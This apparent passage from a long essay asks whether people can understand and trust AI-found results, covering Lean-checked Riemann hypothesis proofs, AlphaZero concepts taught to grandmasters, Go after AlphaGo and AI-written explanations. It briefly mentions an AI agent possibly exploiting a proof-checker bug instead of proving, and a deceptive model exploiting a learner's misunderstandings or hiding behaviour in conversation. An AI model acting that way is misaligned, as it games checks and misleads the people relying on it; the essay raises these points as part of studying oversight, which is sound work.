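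The verifier in these games is also a model, so people who rely on it have moved their trust from one system to another. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that even a system that never makes a false claim, and says "don't know" whenever it is unsure, can't answer some questions that a person who trusts it can. In the simplest version of the argument, a system A examines programs and reports whether they stop. Someone writes a program G that runs A on G itself. If A reports that G stops, G runs forever, and otherwise G stops. Reporting that G stops would make A wrong, and A is never wrong, so it doesn't report this and G stops. A person who trusts A can therefore prove that G stops, but A can never report it.

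A trusted system can still be far better than people at almost everything else despite this result, and a reservoir plan is unlikely to contain a puzzle about the system that wrote it. The theorem also takes trust as given. Panigrahy and Sharan define trust as assuming that a system is accurate, and note that people with incomplete evidence can trust an inaccurate one. If the committee trusts a system because its last forty plans worked, it still has to ask whether those plans were similar enough to this one.

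## What mathematicians have understood of proofs found by AI

In 2026 AI systems proved several theorems that mathematicians had attempted for decades. Computers can check such proofs, so people can ask whether they understand a result without worrying whether it is true. The two most useful cases concern the distribution of prime numbers. Number theorists understood the first proof within two weeks. The second is correct, but nobody can yet explain why it works.

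Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any number x. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that this estimate is never wrong by much more than √x. There are more than two billion billion primes up to 10²⁰, and if the hypothesis is true, the error there is at most about 20 billion. Riemann's own version is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the points where a function called zeta equals zero all lie on a line where the first coordinate, called the real part, is ½. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that the real parts of these zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. If that number were ¾, the error up to 10²⁰ could be around a million billion, which is still small compared with the number of primes.

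### What a Lean check establishes

Before Lean can check a proof, someone has to write it in Lean's programming language. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he uses Lean mainly because of Mathlib, a large library of mathematics others have already written in Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A false claim cannot pass this check by luck, as it can in an interactive proof, so the main technical worry is a bug in the kernel.

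Researchers found a number of such bugs in 2026, partly because AI models had become good at looking for them. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, but Breitner (*Riemann con leche*, 2026) says he has never seen one try unless someone asked it to. One safeguard is to check a proof with several kernels written by different people, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it never accepts a false proof if ordinary set theory is consistent.

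Even a perfect kernel can't check whether a statement means what people intend. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. No proof of it would pass, and someone would soon notice the mistake. A misstatement that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

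People therefore have to read the statement, and the amount of reading varies widely. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts twenty-odd lines for the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised form, but a recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. Buzzard's post on Xena adds that OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of its results in October, and that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. The water committee would face a harder version of this task, since it would have to define a clean reservoir exactly before any program could check that a plan produces one.

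A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof published with it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They showed that the result's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. A reader of the written proof would be trying to understand an argument that Lean had not checked.

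### The quasi-Riemann proof

OpenAI announced its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis on 6 October, as one of 377 results. Thirteen days later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had unpacked this proof, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs. The proof relies on hidden connections between old concepts, though mathematicians had expected one to need new concepts. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

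This is good evidence that people can understand a result they had not managed to find themselves. The result is also important because, according to Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, most of the known consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

The readers were unusually well prepared, however. Dunn and Radziwiłł had pioneered some of the techniques the proof uses, so they already had much of the background needed to understand an explanation. The proof also stood out from hundreds of others, and number theorists had good reason to study it first. Most of the other papers haven't received such attention. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) relays a complaint that most of them, perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts.

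### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions. Alpöge released 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines in total, without a paper. Only one of the files had any comments, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026).

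The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined carefully, and several kernels accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which an independent kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports similar checks at MIT. Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Anthropic's own coding tool, but the kernels determined whether the proof passed.

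*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) notes that no human has read the code through. At ten seconds a line, reading its 17 million lines would take about 47,000 hours, or about 16 years at eight hours a day with no days off. Ten seconds is probably too little for a line of research mathematics, and at the end the reader might have followed the steps without understanding why the theorem is true.

Nobody has given a reliable figure for how long the proof would be in ordinary prose. Alpöge first said that it ran to more than 250,000 pages, but a few days later he said he had been joking. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages but gives no source. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) still gave the first figure on 4 December, after Alpöge had withdrawn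 it. Alpöge also wrote that he couldn't have produced anything readable anyway, and that he expected most of the material to be unnecessary.

He was soon proved right about the second point. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The compact edition passed every check Rubinstein ran on it. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, the compact edition would take about 26 days to read and the readable one about 104.

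### How much people have worked out

Mathematicians have an outline of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The online atlas *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides the argument into fourteen components and summarises it in three stages.

The first stage shows that a weighted sum over the primes up to x stays below roughly √x throughout certain long stretches of numbers, each running from some large number Y to Y^(3/2). The second stage shows that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would break this limit. For example, a zero with real part 0.6 would make the sum swing by about x^0.6. At x = 10²⁰ that is about 10¹², while the limit is about 10¹⁰. So there can be no zeros to the right of the line. The third stage uses a symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs each zero on one side of the line with a zero on the other. Since there are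 none on the right, there are none on the left, and all the zeros must be on the line.

Number theorists understand the methods in the second and third stages well, so the difficulty is in the first, which uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. At x = 10²⁰, the chain would have about ten billion links. Mathematicians often handle chains of any length by proving something about a typical link, but people still have to learn what makes these particular chains work.

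Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Someone who works through the guide can see how the theorem follows from these thirteen hypotheses but has to take them on trust. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

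For comparison, on the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil had meant to wait another year. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself considers it far from ready.

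Alpöge's code proves the theorem but gave experts almost nothing to read. They can read Masullo's draft and argue with it, though it may not prove the theorem. Close reading also seems to be slow. At ten minutes a page, the draft would take about 20 eight-hour days, but the mathematician Brian Conrad had already been reading it for months.

### Depth or poor exposition

Some of the difficulty comes from the way AI systems write. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with Mathlib. One of its measures is how much shorter a proof could be if its author proved each repeated passage once and then reused it. If a 1,000-step proof contains the same 50-step passage ten times, proving the passage once and citing it after that would save about 440 steps. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73 per cent of the possible savings,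 while OpenAI's achieve 31 per cent.

Part of this gap comes from automation, the commands that make Lean fill in routine steps. Among proofs that use no automation, the figures are 86 per cent for Mathlib and 55 per cent for OpenAI. Aryal also found that 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs are longer with their intermediate claims than they would be without them, compared with 13 per cent in Mathlib. This is bad for readers, because a human author usually states an intermediate claim to mark an idea worth remembering. Mathlib is a demanding standard, though, since experts review what goes into it. Aryal's study came out a month before the Riemann proof, so it did not measure that proof.

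In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied much simpler mathematics. They asked three AI models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only the definitions, the basic assumptions and earlier propositions. About 40 per cent of the models' citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 per cent in the standard English edition. The models tended to prove results again from first principles where Euclid would cite an established theorem. This makes a proof harder to follow, because a reader who knows a theorem can treat it as a single step.

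The difference is partly in what the proofs cite, since Euclid often relied on a definition without mentioning it. Li and colleagues judged that about 68 per cent of the proofs by one model, Claude Opus 4.6, followed Euclid's reasoning at a different level of detail, and about 27 per cent took a different route. Different routes were more common for propositions with long human proofs. Among the newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 took a different route in only 7 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 35 per cent, so a more capable model is not necessarily further from human ways of proving things.

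The rewriting of the Riemann proof is stronger evidence that poor exposition was a large part of the problem. Jay reports that volunteers could cut only about 8 per cent of the original by deleting unused code, but Sernau's team made it more than 200 times shorter in a few days by rewriting it. Anyone who saw only the first version might have concluded that the proof was too long for a person to read. In a smaller example from theHigherGeometer's post, a reader struggling with OpenAI's paper on the unique games conjecture, a problem in theoretical computer science, asked Claude for a better-written version and got one.

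As with Nicod's single axiom, the shortest version is not the easiest to read. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one because it adds explanations and a clearer structure.

The original's length also makes the argument look stranger than it is. Only 6.6 per cent of the code was the final argument, according to Jay. The rest was for building the tools that the argument needed, many of them mature theories that Mathlib did not yet contain. A human author could have cited these theories in a few words because specialists already understand them, but few people understand all of them. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Mathematicians may be able to overcome this lack of knowledge by dividing up the work, although someone will still have to see how the parts fit together.

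It is less clear how much of the proof is new. Zador, who warns readers that he is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell. He compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that Deep Blue used in chess. The Lean and Mathlib communities say they look forward to explanations of the "new ideas" in the proof. Both could be right, because a new way of combining old theories is also a new idea, as the quasi-Riemann proof showed. If the Riemann proof also combines old theories in a new way, people have a good chance of understanding it. If it works only because an enormous number of separate facts happen to fit together, they may learn little more than that it is correct.

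### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians faced a similar situation in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to help produce the first correct proof of the four-colour theorem. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. The computer checked that each arrangement could be replaced by a smaller one, and that any four-colouring of the resulting map would lead to a four-colouring of the original. Since the smaller map needs only four colours, the original does too, which contradicts the assumption.

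The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether an argument was really a proof if no mathematician had surveyed all of it. Haken did not think the missing details were a great loss. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* recalls his estimate that the computer could have printed the whole proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas simplified the proof, reducing the list to 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier checked the theorem with a proof assistant similar to Lean. But when AI systems began to solve open problems two decades later, there was still no proof that a person could check by hand. Mathematicians can explain the strategy in a paragraph, but nobody knows a general reason why all the arrangements can be replaced, and there may not be one.

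The four-colour proof suggests that people can understand a proof's strategy long before they understand all of it, and that they may never understand the rest. The Riemann proof may be harder to understand. Appel and Haken devised their own strategy and left the tedious work to the computer, whereas Alpöge, quoted by McBurnett, says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". People therefore have to recover some of the ideas as well as the details. But if the hard part of the Riemann proof is a general method, as the atlas's outline suggests, it may eventually be easier to explain than the computer's part of the four-colour proof, which is a long list of separate cases.

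### What a proof is for

Some philosophers think that understanding a proof matters more than checking the code. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people should be able to understand a proof, share it and gain insight from it. They point out that for most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. A proof also lets people believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can go through it themselves. On this view, a derivation that nobody can understand does not serve the purpose of a proof, even if every step is valid.

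De Toffoli and Duede accept that human proofs fall short of this ideal. Published proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and mathematicians often trust one another on subjects outside their own. But a specialist can usually examine a doubtful step and explain to others why it is sound.

A defender of the Lean proof can reply that nobody has to take Anthropic's word for it either. Jay reports that an ordinary machine with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory can rebuild the compact edition in one or two hours, once Mathlib is installed. People who do this rely on programs they could inspect and on kernels that different people wrote. De Toffoli and Duede could answer that the machine gives them a verdict without any reasons, which is true. But some of their three requirements can also be met without the others. A determined specialist might read every line of the compact edition within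 a year, and so check the theorem without relying on anyone's word. Like the student who memorised a logic proof, the specialist might still have no insight into it.

Other mathematicians expect insight to come later. According to forecasts relayed by theHigherGeometer, people will read, understand and, where necessary, repair the AI proofs, then write enlightening versions, all of which "will take time". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose view Torres summarises, thinks distilling the ideas of the Riemann proof will take years. Tao wants mathematicians to care less about who proves a theorem first and more about "proof digestion". He thinks the most valuable stage comes when a result finally gets "its right proof rather than its first proof", as McBurnett quotes him.

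The two sides disagree over the word "proof", but both want understanding, and neither thinks that the Lean code provides it. They differ over whether the Riemann hypothesis now counts as settled, which affects who gets credit and how much effort mathematicians put into explaining it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which in 2000 offered a million dollars for a proof, has not decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules predate AI, as Forshaw reports. De Toffoli and Duede seem right that mathematicians would lose something important if they stopped at the Lean certificate. That is a reason to keep trying to understand the proof, but not to doubt the theorem or to think that the effort will fail.

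### What would settle the matter

A shorter list of unproved hypotheses in Rubinstein's guide would be one sign of progress. If specialists replaced all thirteen with arguments that other specialists can read, people could at least follow the whole proof.

To show that they understand why the proof works, mathematicians would have to answer questions about what would happen if something were different, such as the function it is applied to. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has much the same symmetry as zeta but has zeros off the critical line, so any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must fail for it. Someone who understood Alpöge's proof could say which step fails for that function and why, and might be able to adapt the method to other functions without asking Claude.

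A good explanation might be surprisingly short. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* describes how the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster told Tao the main ideas of another AI-assisted proof, about fluid flow, in a half-hour phone call. Buckmaster could explain them because he had spent a year working on the problem with Alpöge. The essay also mentions a test by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asks whether an AI's methods, however surprising at first, "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural".

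Failure would be harder to establish because Deutsch's view includes no time limit. Specialists who could not answer such questions after twenty years might still find a good explanation later.

The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed a more demanding experiment, described in the same essay. He would give an AI system no outside data or theory and ask it to prove or disprove a conjecture by Srinivasa Ramanujan that people proved only by using elaborate modern theories. Sarnak expects the system to fail. If it succeeded, he says, mathematicians would know that important statements were true without understanding why. Both 2026 proofs used theories that people had already built, which is probably a large part of why specialists could read the first and have begun to map the second. A proof that relied on theories a machine had invented would be a much harder test of human understanding.

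## Whether experts can learn what a stronger machine knows

DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and let it play against itself without seeing any human games, so any ideas it has about good play did not come from people. That makes it a good test of whether experts can learn a machine's own concepts. If they can, teaching might narrow the gap between the water committee and a far more capable system. Cognitive closure would look more plausible if the world's best players learned nothing from AlphaZero.

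Some of AlphaZero's ideas are familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the numbers inside the trained network, although nothing in its training rewarded it for resembling people. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results for another program that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers of calculation encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. Those layers may use ideas that people lack, or the program may have already turned the human concepts into a preference for certain moves and no longer need to keep them separate.

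### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that appear in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

When AlphaZero considers a position, each layer of its network turns the board into a long list of numbers. One of the layers the researchers searched produces 16,384 of them. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of such lists, given by weights v, one for each number. Multiplying every number in a list z by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present.

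They had to find useful directions without knowing what they were looking for. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers compared the chosen line with worse lines from the same search, and solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the list at the same step of a worse line. ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, and keeping it small makes most of them zero. Suppose each list had only three numbers, (4, 1, 7) on the chosen line and (2, 1, 9) on the worse one. The weights (1, 0, 0) would give scores of 4 and 2, so the concept might be whatever the first number tracks. Reversing the inequality finds plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

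To find advanced ideas, they used positions where AlphaZero disagreed with an earlier version of itself. The earlier version was 75 Elo points weaker, so the later one should score about 61 per cent against it.

The researchers then discarded candidates that could not be taught. For each candidate, they collected positions in which it accounted for AlphaZero's plan. As the student, they chose a much earlier version of the program that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. These students improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Many of the original candidates were known ideas or applied to only one position, so this figure does not estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge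 is unteachable.

Finally, the researchers checked for novelty by running AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the same network. In one layer, the human games varied along 7,857 independent directions and AlphaZero's along 8,269. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would have passed both tests.

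### Four grandmasters

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four held or had held a world championship title. Each player was given a different set of three or four concepts and tried four puzzles for each concept. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, without any labels or explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

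| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for that average. But because scores can only change by whole puzzles, this mix of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than they report.

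In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, so White could give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six, and still have the better game. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

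Someone who sees why the pawn matters can say what would change if it were elsewhere, the ability Grimm associates with understanding why. The puzzle scores counted only moves, so they did not test this ability directly. But the players also wrote down their thoughts, and one explained an AlphaZero queen move in ordinary terms, saying that it stopped a knight, protected a pawn and prepared a later advance. Players were less confident in other comments, describing some of the ideas as "not natural" or as hard to spot even after they had seen the answer.

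According to the Lichess post, the players may already have known the concepts. People often recognise an idea in a position but reject it because they miss one critical move further on. The positions with and without the bishop's detour look almost identical, and only careful calculation shows that one favours White and the other Black. If this is right, the grandmasters may have learned where calculation was worth the effort, which is useful but a smaller achievement than learning a new idea.

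The study's results do not distinguish between these possibilities, because it had no control group of grandmasters. The researchers compared their computer students with others trained on random AlphaZero positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions. Looking at a dozen surprising solutions of any kind might encourage a player to try stranger moves. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain, though they think players who search for unusual ideas every day would be less affected. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance.

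Even taken at face value, the scores reveal little about most of what AlphaZero knows, because the researchers chose concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples. Their human students were among the top 0.004 per cent of ranked players and had spent most of their lives acquiring the background that makes such examples informative. The water committee has no equivalent of these players. Still, the study shows that the best human players can probably learn some ideas a machine developed alone, with very little teaching.

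### Go after AlphaGo

The board game Go provides evidence from many more people over a longer period. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move, move 37 of the second game. Free programs of similar strength appeared the following year, and professionals could study with them as much as they liked.

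*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 and found that their decisions clearly improved after superhuman AI appeared. The study used a superhuman program, KataGo, to estimate the chance of winning after each player's move and after the program's own choice. If the program's move gave a 52 per cent chance and the player's gave 49 per cent, the player's move scored 97 out of 100. There had been reason to expect players to learn little, because the process behind an AI's better decisions is often hidden and too complex for people, as *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) observed.

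Average scores barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the move that first made a game different from every earlier one scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the difference was only 0.09 points, presumably because players had a better idea of which new moves would work.

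A player could improve by memorising a program's moves without understanding them, as Wilkenfeld's fellow student did with the logic proof. To test this, Shin and colleagues removed the human moves that matched the program's choice, about 40 per cent of the total, and found that the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, even though 99 per cent of games are unique by move 21, so nobody could have memorised the right replies. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommendations. Memorisation therefore cannot explain all of the improvement. Professionals might still have absorbed rough habits, such as a preference for certain shapes, without being able to say why they work.

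The timing alone does not prove that the programs caused the change, but *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a useful comparison. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The paper also reports that gains in Go levelled off in less than two years and that younger players gained considerably more than older ones. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 749,190 moves and found the greatest improvement early in the game, where uncertainty is highest.

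Chess shows no similar jump. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades, with no significant effect from recent neural-network engines. Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero's influence had made him "a very different player" in style, so a player can adopt a machine's ideas without measurably better results. Chess players had also trained with superhuman engines for years before AlphaZero and may already have learned much of what was easy to learn, whereas Go players gained their first superhuman program very suddenly.

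AI changed Go less than the story of move 37 suggests. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games between humans since 1600 and found that AI disrupted opening moves only modestly and briefly. Players in the early twentieth century had produced a much greater burst of new openings. The first moves are only a small part of Go strategy, but Beheim's result suggests that human and machine ideas about them were already fairly close.

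In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) conclude from professional matches between 2003 and 2021 that AI advanced knowledge of the game while reducing diversity. If everyone learns the same machine's ideas, fewer people may notice when those ideas are wrong.

### Perfect play without reasons

Chess endgame databases are a harder case because they give the best move in every position they cover without explaining why it is best. *A Database as a Second* says they have had little effect on how grandmasters play. Its main exception is a game from the 1992 Linares tournament, which Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned in a position that might have led to an ending with two bishops against a knight. Timman studied published computer analysis of that ending before play resumed, and he won the game.

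Timman was preparing for a particular position and could ignore most others, so his win does not show that he could have explained the ending in general.

People can sometimes find general rules for such endings without a computer. In 1934 the endgame composer Alexei Troitzky published an analysis of two knights against a pawn, an unusually difficult ending. More than fifty years later, researchers checked two of his claims against a complete database and found them correct in every detail. In the 1990s the grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books drawing explanations from databases of more than twenty kinds of ending, and he expected players to find more explanations that people can follow. These successes don't imply that every ending has a general rule.

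### Explanations written by language models

Michie distinguished three standards of machine learning. A weak system only improves at its task as it sees more data. A strong one also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An ultra-strong one, unlike an endgame database, also helps the people who read those symbols do better on new problems than people who studied the same examples alone.

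*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) defines the improvement from a machine's explanation as E = τₑₓ − τₕ, where τₑₓ is the average score of people who received the explanation and τₕ is the average score of people who taught themselves. Explanations from earlier systems had raised scores by this measure in a simple game and in rediscovering a method of sorting lists, but experts had to write templates to turn the machine's rules into English. Ai and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could do that job.

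The lesson was how to choose an informative test. In the main task, one component of an electrical circuit is faulty, and the learner must decide where to test first. The best test usually splits the possibilities evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them into two groups of four gives one bit of information, while one that separates one fault from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits. The same idea works for finding a blockage in water pipes or a number in an ordered list.

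A program learned the strategy as a set of logical rules. Several language models then explained the rules in plain English, and others graded the explanations. Researchers chose from the top-rated quarter and checked that the explanations were correct. This check was necessary because, for one task, several highly rated explanations ignored the structure of the circuit.

Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 taught themselves, 62 read explanations from the language models, and 42 read short explanations written by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits, pipes or lists. Among the 56 people who did best on their first problem, those with expert explanations did substantially better on circuits than the other two groups, while those with the models' explanations did no better than people who taught themselves. Ai and colleagues looked for this pattern only after the main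 tests had shown no significant differences, so the finding needs to be repeated.

The researchers think the models wrote too much. The experts stated the main rule briefly, while the models wrote longer, more structured text, which can take more effort to absorb than the problem takes to solve unaided. The language models acting as judges did not penalise this. They had also preferred the models' explanations to the experts' templates that had helped people learn in the earlier studies.

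This was not a failure to understand superhuman ideas, since it is easy to explain why halving the possibilities helps. The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, are also well behind today's, and newer ones may teach better. But a developer who evaluated explanations only by having another model grade them could easily miss the problem.

### A teacher that models its pupil

Human teachers notice what a pupil has misunderstood and try something else. In the AlphaZero study, the grandmasters saw fixed solutions and could not ask what would have happened after a different move. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should teach through conversation, building a picture of what the learner knows while the learner builds a picture of the model.

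One proposal draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks slightly too hard to do alone but manageable with help. A chess program that could talk might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring. It could then set manoeuvring puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone, answer the player's questions, and invent a name for a concept that has none. People and the program could use the new word to discuss the concept, as chess players already do with "space" and "initiative".

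The proposal is hard to test because every learner would have a different conversation, and using a second model in place of the learner could repeat the mistake in Ai's experiment. Much also depends on the teacher's honesty. Kim and colleagues warn that the method suits cooperative models and may be the wrong tool where the stakes are high and a model might be deceptive, because a conversation can leave out important behaviour. A deceptive model could also use a learner's misunderstandings to choose a false explanation that the learner would accept.

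For such cases they recommend inspecting the model's internal workings. They also suggest questioning a model while researchers alter parts of its network, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain operations. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with the effects of each change. This might expose some lies, but people would need to be able to interpret the changes.

### When a concept is sure to have a translation

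This teaching assumes that a machine's concept has a human equivalent. Wentworth, who doubts that people can check everything that matters in a plan, has worked with David Lorell on conditions that would guarantee an equivalent exists. They call a concept that meets these conditions a natural latent. A latent is something people don't observe directly but that helps explain what they do observe.

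Suppose a coin lands on heads either 30 or 60 per cent of the time, and nobody knows which. Let X₁ be the record of 1,000 tosses, X₂ the record of another 1,000, and Λ the coin's bias. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, neither record tells us anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either record is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

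The bias meets the mediation condition exactly. It almost meets the redundancy condition, because 1,000 tosses leave practically no doubt about which kind of coin it is.

Suppose that a machine and a person agree on the probability of every possible pair of records, but explain them with different latents, Λₘ for the machine and Λₚ for the person. By the translation theorem, if Λₘ meets the redundancy condition and Λₚ meets the mediation condition, then Λₘ is a function of Λₚ. Anyone who knew the value of the person's latent could in principle work out the machine's. If both latents meet both conditions, each is a function of the other.

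The proof is short. Each record reveals Λₘ. If knowing Λₚ still left some doubt about Λₘ, the two records would share information that Λₚ had missed, and mediation rules that out. The result also survives small errors:

H(Λₘ | Λₚ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λₚ) + H(Λₘ | X₁) + H(Λₘ | X₂)

The term I(X₁; X₂ | Λₚ) is the information the records still share once we know Λₚ. If each term on the right is 0.01 bits, knowing the person's latent leaves at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the machine's latent.

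The guarantee requires redundancy. The person's latent could be the whole of either record, which trivially meets the mediation condition, and Λₘ then has a translation only if that record reveals it. If each record held one toss instead of 1,000, the bias would still mediate but neither toss would reveal it, so two people could predict the tosses equally well using hidden variables that do not translate into each other.

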